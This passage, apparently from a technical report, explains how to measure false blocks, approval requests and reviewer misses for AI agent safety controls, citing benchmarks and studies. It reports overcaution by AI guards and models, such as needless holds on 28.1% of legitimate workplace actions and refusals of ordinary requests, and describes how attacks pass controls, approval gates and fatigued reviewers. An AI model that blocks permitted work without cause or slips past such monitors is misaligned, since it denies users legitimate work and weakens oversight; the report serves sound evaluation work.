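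Ndebugre reports an upper bound of 0.22% for BACGUARD, which matches a different method, the *Wilson interval*. This interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within *z* standard errors of *p*. For a two-sided 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. When the observed rate is zero, the condition is:

*p*² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). With 1,732 requests, that is 3.84/1,735.84, or 0.22%.

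The 0.17% and 0.22% bounds differ mainly because the first is one-sided and the second comes from a two-sided interval. The 3/*n* rule puts the whole 5% chance of error above the bound, whereas a two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side. An exact calculation with 2.5% on the upper side would give about 3.69/*n*, or 0.21%. The Wilson formula's normal approximation accounts for the rest. Either bound is acceptable, but a table comparing controls should use the same one for all of them.

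The 3/*n* rule also helps testers plan how many requests to run. To show that the false block rate is below 1%, they need about 300 independent requests with no false blocks. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. One false block among 300 requests raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

When a test does find false blocks, the Wilson interval gives both a lower and an upper limit. Auto mode falsely blocked 0.4% of 10,000 calls, which gives an interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.54%. If errors were independent, those rates would mean that between 45% and 66% of 200-call tasks had at least one false block. These intervals don't account for wrong labels or for differences between test requests and real use.

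### When requests are variants of one another

The formulas above assume that each request provides separate evidence. Ten versions of the same email request with only the names changed provide much less evidence than ten unrelated requests, because a control that misjudges one version will probably misjudge the others.

BACGUARD's 810 decisions on benign requests to one application came from repeating only 27 requests. The hybrid version blocked none of them, and Ndebugre gives an upper limit of 0.5% on its false-block rate. Treating the 27 requests as the sample gives a one-sided upper bound of about 10%, which still assumes that the requests are unrelated and typical of real use.

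RuntimeTickets has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 9.2% for its overkill rate, which corresponds to 38 benign runs. Their other published percentages imply that these runs came from only 11 pairs of benign and malicious add-on packages, tested with several combinations of agent and model. Treating the 11 benign packages as the sample gives a one-sided upper bound of about 24%. The results are therefore weak evidence that RuntimeTickets blocks less legitimate work than the fixed list, which wrongly blocked two runs.

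When a test has produced some false blocks, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole sources. A source might be a template, a task or an original log entry. The procedure, called a *cluster bootstrap*, works as follows:

1. Group the requests by source.
2. Draw sources at random until there are as many as in the original test, allowing the same source to come up more than once.
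3. Include every request from each source drawn, and calculate the false block rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Shavit used this method with tasks as the sources and 2,000 repetitions. In the original audit, 26.5% of benign calls were flagged, and the method gave an interval from 16.3% to 37.5%. Treating the 275 calls as independent would have given an interval half as wide, from about 21.7% to 32.1%.

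The bootstrap fails if there were no false blocks. Every resample then also has a rate of zero, so the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The tester should instead use the 3/*n* rule with the number of sources as *n*, or the exact formula if there are fewer than about 30 sources.

### Comparing two controls on the same requests

The intervals for two controls can overlap even when the evidence for a difference is strong. In Shavit's test, the share of tasks with a flagged call had an interval of 30.3% to 52.6% before the two changes and 17.1% to 38.2% after them. Comparing these intervals doesn't account for both versions having judged the same tasks, some of which are hard for any version of the audit and affect both results equally. When Shavit calculated the difference within each resample, the reduction was 13.2 percentage points, with an interval of 6.6 to 21.1, which excludes zero.

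*McNemar's test* applies the same principle to a simple count of false blocks. It ignores the requests on which the two controls agree and compares the number blocked only by the first control with the number blocked only by the second. Suppose two controls judge 400 unrelated benign requests, with these invented results.

| | B blocks | B allows |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 8 | 12 |
| A allows | 2 | 378 |

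On the same 400 requests, control A has a false block rate of 5% (20 requests) and control B has a rate of 2.5% (10 requests). They disagree on 14 requests, with A alone blocking 12 and B alone blocking 2. If the two controls were equally prone to false blocks, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 1.3%. An ordinary comparison of the two rates, which treats them as if they came from different sets of requests, gives about 6%.

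With many disagreements, the tester can use an approximation instead of the exact coin-toss calculation. If *b* is the number of requests that only A blocked and *c* the number that only B blocked, the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a chance of less than 5%. With only 14 disagreements, the exact calculation is safer.

McNemar's test also assumes that the requests are unrelated. If 10 of the 12 requests that only A blocked were variants of one template, B's apparent advantage would come mostly from a single mistake. The tester could count each template once, according to which control blocked more of its variants, or resample whole templates and recalculate the difference between the controls each time.

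When Gao and colleagues compared individual runs, a difference as large as the one between RuntimeTickets and the fixed list had a 3% chance of occurring if the two were equally secure. They then counted each pair of packages once, using a slightly different definition of a successful attack. RuntimeTickets did better on every pair where the two controls differed, but the calculated chance rose to 6%. That result corresponds to only five differing pairs, which are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test even if all five favour the same control.

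## Scoring requests sent to a person separately from refusals

A test that reports only passes and blocks has to count each request sent to a person as one or the other. The rule for choosing is called the *decision convention*, and changing it can change an error rate severalfold even when the control stays the same.

### One test run with two false-positive rates

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built the layered defence CASCADE and then audited their own test of it, record by record. They ran three configurations on the same 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious and 1,521 benign:

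- *Rules alone* used 93 text patterns and either blocked a text or let it through.
- The *pipeline* combined a different set of rules with a comparison against known examples, and could refer a text to a person.
- The *pipeline with model review* also had a local language model, Llama 3, check some of the referred texts. The model could turn a referral into a block.

| Configuration | Benign allowed | Benign referred | Benign blocked | Malicious allowed | Malicious referred | Malicious blocked |
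|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 1,429 | 0 | 92 | 1,355 | 0 | 2,124 |
| Pipeline | 1,343 | 155 | 23 | 182 | 3,269 | 28 |
| Pipeline with model review | 1,343 | 106 | 72 | 182 | 1,826 | 1,471 |

The pipeline sent 68.5% of the texts to a person. Its false-positive and detection rates don't show this, whether or not referrals count as blocks. If they do, the pipeline has a false-positive rate of 11.70% and catches 94.77% of the malicious texts, so it looks like an effective but somewhat overcautious detector. If only outright blocks count, the false-positive rate is 1.51% and the pipeline catches 0.80% of the malicious texts, so it appears to block almost nothing.

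Whether referrals count as blocks also determines which configuration has the lower false-positive rate on benign texts. The configuration with rules alone never refers anything to a person, so its rate is 6.05% either way. That is about half the pipeline's rate if referrals count as blocks, and four times the pipeline's rate if they don't.

The 68.5% referral rate is high mainly because about 70% of the texts were malicious. If the pipeline's referral rates for benign and malicious texts each stayed the same, it would refer only about 10% of almost entirely benign traffic. Other systems may refer more than that, because the standard wrappers in CASCADE's test texts made many benign texts easier to pass.

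The 1.51% is also misleading because all 23 benign blocks came from a component designed to inspect the system's replies. The test had no replies, so the software gave this component the first 100 characters of each input, and it blocked texts containing words such as "password" or "token". One was a question about resetting a forgotten password. The stages meant to judge the input referred some benign texts but blocked none.

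Early in the run, those stages also stopped blocking malicious texts. They blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952, because the software used different thresholds while it was warming up. Twelve of the blocked texts reappeared later word for word, and the pipeline referred them to a person instead. When referrals were counted as blocks, the order of the texts changed the classification of only one, so the two-class results showed almost no sign of the fault.

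### What the model reviewer changed

If referrals count as blocks, the pipeline caught 3,297 malicious texts and wrongly flagged 178 benign ones, both with and without the model reviewer.

The reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them malicious and 49 benign. It cut the share of texts sent to a person from 68.5% to 38.6%, but raised the number of benign texts blocked outright from 23 to 72.

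The reviewer classified 90 of the referred texts as harmless, and 57 of them were. A rule in the pipeline kept all 90 waiting for a person, so the two-class results did not change. Releasing them would have reduced the false positives from 178 to 121 and raised the number of missed malicious texts from 182 to 215.

The reviewer's usefulness depends on the share of requests that are malicious. In the test, 97% of the referrals it turned into blocks were malicious. If a system received 10,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and the rates stayed the same, the reviewer would block about 360 requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. About 319 of those would be legitimate. The person would have a third less work, mostly because the reviewer had blocked legitimate requests.

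### Counting "ask" as permission

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* uses the opposite convention. Its gate sits outside the agent and returns allow, ask or deny. The headline figures count "ask" as if the action had run, because an agent working alone, or a hijacked one, might approve its own requests. The study also defines a strict alternative, which counts an action as run only if the gate allowed it or someone explicitly overrode a denial, but the headline comparisons don't use it.

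Counting "ask" as permission can overstate how many attacks get through and understate how often legitimate work is held up. For comparison with the gate, the study used three language models, each of which judged 150 operations five times. The models were instructed to seek approval before anything dangerous. Thirty of the operations were ordinary work. The middle column below uses the majority of the five answers for each operation, and the last column uses individual answers.

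| Model | Ordinary operations that did not run | Answers on ordinary operations that asked for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 62.7% |

DeepSeek's model asked for approval in almost two-thirds of its answers about ordinary work but still got a perfect score on it. Some failures are also lost in the majority vote. Claude Opus 5 refused or gave an unreadable answer 18 times out of 150 (12%), but only one operation counts as not run.

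The third model, GPT-6 Astra, has the worst possible security score because all 59 disguised attacks were counted as successful. It asked for approval in 32.7% of its answers across all 150 operations, so some of the "successful" attacks may have been requests that an attentive person would have denied.

Counting every "ask" as permission gives the highest attack success rate consistent with the control's decisions, and the lowest rate of blocked legitimate work. Counting every "ask" as a refusal does the reverse. A tester who knows nothing about the approvers can report the higher value of each rate. For CASCADE's pipeline, that means 99.2% of malicious texts let through and 11.7% of benign ones stopped. The lower values, 5.2% and 1.5%, assume an approver who never makes a mistake.

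The study also shows why testers should record each action's final outcome as well as the gate's decision. In a simulation of the deployed system, 6 of 54 ordinary operations (11.1%) failed, although the gate had refused none of them. An operating-system sandbox, which limits where programs can write, stopped them afterwards because it blocked work in the temporary folder that the gate permitted.

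### Leaving undecided cases out

A tester can also drop the undecided cases from the calculation. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) does this in one test of a control that checks where the values in an agent's action came from, such as the user's request or an outsider's email. A classifier labels each action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. A list of values from earlier legitimate runs then clears some of the ambiguous actions, and a language model normally decides the rest, so nothing goes to a person.

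For this test, Sequeira and colleagues removed the language model and left the remaining cases undecided. They calculated the percentages in the two middle columns from decided runs only.

| Classifier | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | 93.7% | 96.3% | 3.1% |
| Rule-based | 85.1% | 96.2% | 31.0% |

The rule-based version left ten times as many cases undecided as the trained version, and those were probably the harder ones. If legitimate runs were as likely as attacks to be undecided, the rule-based version allowed only about 59% of all legitimate runs without help, compared with about 91% for the trained version, and the gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to 32.

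Readers can make this correction because Sequeira and colleagues publish the undecided share beside the other results. That share may be too low. They describe it as a share of runs, but for each of the seven agents it equals the share of individual actions that reached the language model in the full system, and a run with several actions has several chances to end up undecided.

Leaving undecided cases out of the score assumes that they would have turned out like the decided ones, so a control could improve its score by declining to decide difficult cases. The half credit that antivirus testers give for prompts also uses an assumption in place of a missing result.

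### Measures made for three outcomes

Each action in Chen and colleagues' test has one of three right answers: run, ask or refuse. They therefore don't need a decision convention. They score their guard model, Safety Sentry, with the three rates introduced earlier, which measure how often it asks a person about actions that should run (the over-ask rate), lets actions run that it should ask about (the under-ask rate) and refuses actions that it should refuse (refusal recall).

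The test set has 1,436 actions. About half come from agents working on real office software, such as ticketing and file-sharing systems, and the rest from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action independently, using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the whole set. They report 92% human agreement on the final labels, so differences of a few percentage points between guards may reflect disputed labels.

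The table shows results for six of the models. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracy and the other rates, and it may include a few unusable answers.

| Guard | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Refusal recall | Legitimate actions refused (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.7% | 80.1% | 20.1% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 81.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% | 12% |
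| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% | 17% |
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% | 5% |

Several models have a low over-ask rate but a high under-ask rate, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest over-ask rate of the models compared, but it let more than half of the actions that needed approval run without it. The small Qwen model asked about most actions, including four-fifths of those that should have run at once. A guard could get a perfect over-ask rate by never asking, or a perfect under-ask rate by always asking.

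Claude Opus 4.7 looks balanced on those two rates, but it refused about one in six legitimate actions. Its scores on each class suggest that it should have sent most of these actions to a person. None of the three rates includes these false blocks, which were roughly twice as common as its unnecessary requests for approval.

Refusal recall also doesn't separate actions a model let run from those it sent to a person, who could still have stopped them. GPT-5.5 refused 52% of the actions it should have refused, but the other 48% could include both kinds.

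For each right answer, the shares of requests that are run, sent to a person and refused add up to 100%, so two of them determine the third. Fully describing the results for three right answers therefore takes six rates, and Chen and colleagues' measures provide three.

Safety Sentry's lead also comes partly from its training on 7,767 other actions labelled under the same rules, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of the training data, its over-ask rate rose to 16.5% and its under-ask rate to 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower over-ask rate on that service (11.5%) but a higher under-ask rate (20.5%).

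### A threshold that leaves refusals fixed

Safety Sentry has one adjustable setting, which controls how readily it asks. For each action, the guard gives a probability to run, ask and refuse. If refuse is at least as probable as each of the other two, the guard refuses. Otherwise it compares only the other two:

*q* = P(run) ÷ [P(run) + P(ask)]

The action runs if *q* is at least a threshold *τ* and goes to a person if *q* is below *τ*. If the guard gives an action 50% for run, 30% for ask and 20% for refuse, *q* is 0.625, so the action runs when *τ* is 0.50 and goes to a person when *τ* is 0.68. If the guard gives another action 35% for run, 25% for ask and 40% for refuse, it refuses that action at every threshold.

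Chen and colleagues keep refusals fixed when the threshold changes, so an operator who wants fewer interruptions cannot accidentally allow an action that the guard would refuse. This also means that changing the threshold cannot correct a false block. The operator would have to retrain the guard or change the information it has about the user's permissions.

The threshold still affects harmful actions that the guard does not refuse. Suppose the guard scores a data theft at 40% run, 30% ask and 30% refuse. Then *q* is about 0.57, so the theft goes to a person at a threshold of 0.68 but runs at 0.50. Refusal recall is the same at both thresholds, so a tester comparing them also has to count the harmful actions that ran.

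The results in the table use a threshold of 0.68, which gave the lowest sum of over-ask and under-ask rates on the test set. Choosing a threshold on the test data usually makes results look better than they should, but the effect here was small. When Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on separate data, they got 0.65, with rates of 4.6% and 5.1%. The best threshold varied much more between services, from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager.

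### When asking and refusing share a score

Some tests of excessive caution don't distinguish asking from refusing. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gives language models 106 workplace decisions, many of them based on public incidents. Each decision comes just before an agent sends, pays, deletes or changes something. The agent should proceed in 56 cases and hold the action in 50. Asking for clarification, requesting approval, escalating and blocking all count as a hold.

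Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those they should have held. In one case, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held this action. In a matching case, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm the legal authority, the recipient's eligibility and due process. 24 of the 30 combinations held this action too.

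This scoring treats asking a supervisor to confirm the single notice as the same error as refusing to send it. Confirming the notice might take the supervisor a minute, while a refusal might mean the supervisor has to send it by hand. The 28.1% combines both errors in unknown proportions, so it is only an upper limit on the false block rate and on the unnecessary approval rate. The models also suggest one of five next steps, which the scoring ignores. Rescoring the answers by that step wouldn't fully separate the two errors, because none of the five options is outright refusal.

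The 50 cases that call for a hold have a similar problem. If an action needs a manager's approval, a model that refuses it outright is scored as fully correct. The 1.0% figure includes only actions that went ahead when someone should have stopped or checked them.

The rate of needless holds also depends heavily on the labels and the choice of cases. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three raters, the rate rose to 41.1%. When they left out 17 cases in which the test software had added a risk warning, it fell to 19.4%. Needless holds far outnumbered wrong permissions each time, but the rate varies too much to be a good basis for comparing this benchmark's results with another's.

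### When nobody answers

An unnecessary approval request delays legitimate work even when a person approves it. If nobody answers, the work is never done, and the user is no better off than after a refusal.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system that denies requests left unanswered for too long, and its record doesn't attribute those denials to any person. When the system runs unattended, its sandbox refuses any request for wider access. In one test, an agent told to perform a forbidden operation asked for wider access on its own initiative, and the sandbox refused because there was no way to reach an approver.

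A control can also look more secure when nobody is available to approve requests. In the study, four of the 94 disguised attacks run against the real sandbox failed because the action needed approval and nobody could give it. With a person present, those four requests would have gone to that person, who might have approved them.

For legitimate requests, the effect of missing approvers is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the false block rate, *a* the share of legitimate requests that go to a person, and *s* the share of those that someone approves in time. Then:

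share of legitimate requests that never run = *f* + *a*(1 − *s*)

For CASCADE's pipeline, *f* is 1.5% and *a* is 10.2%. If someone approves every referred benign request in time, 1.5% of benign requests never run. If someone approves 80% of them in time, about 3.6% never run, and if nobody answers, 11.7% never run. The two false-positive rates that seemed to contradict each other, 1.5% and 11.7%, therefore describe the same control with a perfect approver and with no approver.

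With the model reviewer added, the same 80% gives about 6.1%, because the reviewer refuses some requests that a person would have approved. The reviewer leaves this figure unchanged only if nobody ever answers.

A correct referral can also go unanswered. In the invented test of 200 requests at the start of this report, the control refused 6 of the 120 legitimate requests (5%) and sent another 23 to a person, 8 unnecessarily and 15 because the policy required approval. If the agent worked overnight with nobody available, all 29 (24%) would never run. Loosening the control would be the wrong remedy for the 15 requests it referred correctly. The team could instead arrange approval in advance or have someone on call.

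It is best to reserve the term "false block" for outright refusals and to count expired requests separately. Otherwise, a control's false block rate would change with the approvers' working hours. For a system that always runs unattended, however, the share of legitimate requests that never run, for any reason, is the more useful main figure to report.

A tester can measure the difference by running the legitimate requests twice, once with a stand-in who approves each one promptly and once with nobody to answer. The report should state the time limit for a reply, since far more requests will expire with a two-minute limit than with an overnight one. It should also state whether the agent continues other work while it waits, because one unanswered request might otherwise hold up a whole job.

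### The rates to publish

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the decision convention, the number of requests with each outcome, the referral rate and the share of denials that were correct. The last two depend on the mix of traffic. With the model reviewer in place, 95% of the denials in their test were correct, but that share would fall to about 8% if one request in a hundred were hostile.

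A full table of counts, with the right answer in the rows and the control's decision in the columns, is therefore the most useful thing to publish. Readers can then calculate rates under any scoring convention and for any mix of traffic. If there is room for only a few rates, they should include at least the following, shown for CASCADE's pipeline.

| Rate | Without model reviewer | With model reviewer |
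|---|---|---|
| False block rate | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Unnecessary approval rate | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Missed approval rate (requests that needed approval but ran without it) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hostile requests allowed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Hostile requests sent to a person | 94.0% | 52.5% |
| Referral rate in the test | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Referral rate with 1 hostile request in 100 | 11.0% | 7.4% |

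The missed approval rate is blank because CASCADE's texts were labelled only as malicious or benign, so "ask a person" was never the right answer. A test of a control that can ask a person should include some requests for which asking is correct. Without them, every referral of a legitimate request counts as a mistake, and the control gets no credit for asking when it should.

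## Measuring what the approval step costs and catches

When a control sends a request to a person for approval, the outcome depends on that reviewer, so a tester has to measure the reviewer as well as the control. The *miss rate* is the share of attacks sent for review that the reviewer approves, and the *false denial rate* is the share of legitimate requests sent for review that the reviewer denies.

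### Combining the control's errors with the reviewer's

The errors of the two stages combine as follows:

final attack success = share of attacks allowed + (share of attacks sent to a person × miss rate)

final false blocks = share of legitimate requests refused + (share of legitimate requests sent to a person × false denial rate)

The attack formula assumes that every attack that runs does harm. The false-block formula leaves out requests that nobody answers.

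CASCADE's pipeline allowed 5.2% of malicious texts and sent 94.0% to a person. If that person missed 10% of attacks and wrongly denied 3% of legitimate requests, 14.6% of the malicious texts would get through and the final false block rate would be 1.8%. Adding the model reviewer would change these rates to 10.5% and 4.9%, so it would stop about four more of every 100 malicious texts and block about three more of every 100 legitimate ones.

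Both reviewer rates have to come from the kinds of request that the control refers to the reviewer. If the control settles the easy cases, it leaves the hard ones to the reviewer, who will probably make more mistakes on them than on an average request.

### How often testers stopped a dangerous command

Anthropic measured the miss rate directly in August 2026, while assessing its own product before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

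The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Both stopped 137 commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If a tester had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands that ran would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the 11% that auto mode would not have stopped.

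If the person reviewing texts in CASCADE's pipeline missed 86.4% of attacks, as these testers did, about 86% of malicious texts would get through without the model reviewer and 51% with it. The model reviewer would stop 36 more malicious texts in every hundred, for the same three extra false blocks. Whether an automated second check is worth its false blocks depends heavily on how careful the person is.

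Anthropic's experiment tested people and the classifier only on dangerous commands, so the comparison favours whichever blocks more and doesn't measure how often people denied safe commands. Auto mode's 0.4% false block rate comes from a different set of commands.

The setting could bias the miss rate in either direction. The testers weren't protecting their own code, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

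Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people did in each.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering many of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Part of the drop could therefore come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

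In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. If 97% of prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. The approval rate is more useful for estimating false denials. If nearly all prompts are legitimate, users wrongly deny at most about 3% of them.

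Changes over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval rates for changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so easier reviews probably don't explain the rise. Better code from the agents could still explain some of it, because approval rates don't distinguish justified trust from inattention.

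Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that the review step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains.

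These reports come from people with complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. But Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A user who has turned prompts off has a miss rate of 100% in the formula for attack success.

### People who wrote their own permission rules

One way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, or actions that went beyond the tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

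Participants used one of three designs. With per-action approval, they decided on all 18 actions. With automated review, a language model had already chosen eight actions to run without asking and the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to refer to the participant. With user-written rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

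| Design | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Overreach approved when shown | All overreach that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 18.0 | 142 s | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 120 s | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "allow" rules let 6.1% run and "ask" rules sent 81.2% to the participants, who approved 66.8% of those. By the two-stage formula, 60.4% of the overreach actions ran (6.1% + 81.2% × 66.8%).

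After adjustment, this design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the user-written-rules group later, without random assignment, but found a similar result among those randomly assigned.

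It is unclear why this group approved more. Its members saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules makes people more lenient.

Approving overreach is also not always a mistake, since users may welcome something they didn't request. In each group, at least 84% of the people who saw the prompt approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% to 48% approved a public post about the user's travels. There is stronger evidence of error in the rules group, where participants approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, although some may have changed their minds.

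Participants also denied actions that the task required. Those who decided on every action denied 5.9% of the required ones. With automated review, each participant saw only three of the 11 required actions: two deletions and a $35 payment. In that group, 3.1% of all required actions did not run, so participants denied about 11% of the ones they saw. Asking less often seems to have lowered the final false block rate, even though participants denied a larger share of the required actions they saw. The drop is small and could be partly chance.

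Firm "never" rules blocked 11 required actions as well as 31 overreach actions. Of the 31, 20 were attempts to read private data, which no task required. In the other three categories, the rules blocked as many required actions as overreach actions, 11 of each. A rule about deletion, for instance, applied equally to a duplicate itinerary and an old timesheet.

The rules also did not reliably reduce total time compared with per-action approval. Participants spent about nine seconds on each prompt and roughly half a minute setting up the rules. The rules could save more time over many days because users set them only once. The simulation involved no actual money or messages, and people might decide differently when mistakes have real consequences.

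### Reviewers simulated by rules and models

Many studies use software in place of the person who approves actions. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser agent that shows a confirmation card built from the action about to run. Instead of a user, a fixed rule denied any action that the system had marked as an elevated risk and approved the rest.

The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no confirmation step. It asked for 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, and the false block rate was 0%. Because the simulated user followed the system's own risk label, this rate measures how often the system mislabelled a legitimate action badly enough to stop the task. It does not measure how often people would deny a legitimate action.

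The legitimate tasks were also easy to label, because each either had no outside recipient or used a recipient or amount that the user had given. With only 11 of these tasks, the 95% upper bound on the false block rate would be about 24%, even if they were typical of real use. Irshad and colleagues say that measuring real catch rates and fatigue requires a study with human participants.

*Approve What, Exactly?* used simulated approvers on 97 benign tasks from AgentDojo. The agent completed all of them with no false blocks, averaging 0.75 prompts per task, with a range of 0.3 to 1.6 across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. One of the simulated approvers compares the card with the call that the task implies, so it approves every correct call by design. The result is a useful check that the software can complete ordinary work, and the prompt counts don't depend on how people behave. However,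 real people might deny some correct calls.

Language models can make less predictable mistakes. In the same study, 15 models judged 11 benign near misses and denied them 16% of the time when shown a card built from the actual call. Individual models' rates ranged from 0% to 39%. Most of the denials resulted from a fault in the test, which used placeholder text for the contents of messages and uploads. The models cited the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 denials. Without those, the rate is about 2%, and all the remaining denials concern a single request.

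When given only the agent's own description of each action, which left out details shown on the card, the models denied none of the near misses. More information can therefore raise the false denial rate, so a tester should make the displayed content match real use.

Neither kind of simulation replaces a test in which people decide on both unsafe and legitimate requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives a design that a tester could copy. It assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each, and had each person decide on 12 requests, including unsafe and legitimate ones. It measured decision time and workload as well as the answers. When calculating uncertainty, a tester should resample reviewers rather than individual decisions, because the 240 decisions for each screen come from only 20 people.

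### When asking is worth the cost

Asking takes a person's time, and acting alone risks an expensive error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for choosing between them. Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is right, *c*ₗ the labour cost of asking a person and *c*ᵥ the cost of a wrong action. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥ, and asking costs *c*ₗ. The system should therefore act alone when:

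*p* > 1 − *c*ₗ ÷ *c*ᵥ

If a review costs $2 of someone's time and an error costs $100, the ratio is 1 to 50 and the threshold is 0.98. At a ratio of 1 to 4, the threshold is 0.75.

The rule assumes that both costs are fixed and known, and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The last assumption is easy to relax when the decision is whether to allow an action or ask about it. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of attacks, asking prevents only 1 − *m* of the expected harm. The system should then allow the action without asking when:

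*p* > 1 − *c*ₗ ÷ [(1 − *m*) × *c*ᵥ]

If the reviewer misses 86.4% of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, and the ratio is 1 to 50, the threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.85. At that threshold, asking this reviewer about an action with a 15% chance of being an attack prevents too little harm to justify the time. Such an action is still not safe to run, and refusing it may be the better choice.

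The rule also requires accurate confidence estimates. At a threshold of 0.98, a system that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points will act without asking whenever the true chance is above 0.93. At a true chance of 0.93, the expected loss from acting is 3.5 times that from asking.

Errors of that size are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or ask. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which they switched from asking to acting also varied. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the related GPT-5-nano.

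Telling a model the costs may not be enough to change this. At a cost ratio of 1 to 4, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62.0% of the time without that information and 63.9% with it. The figure rose to 78.8% when the model could also reason at length before answering. A tester should therefore measure when a control asks for approval instead of assuming that its instructions determine this.

### When asking more could make a system less safe

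The cost rule treats reviews as independent. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) considers what happens if each review makes the next one less reliable. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, as safe, needing approval or forbidden.

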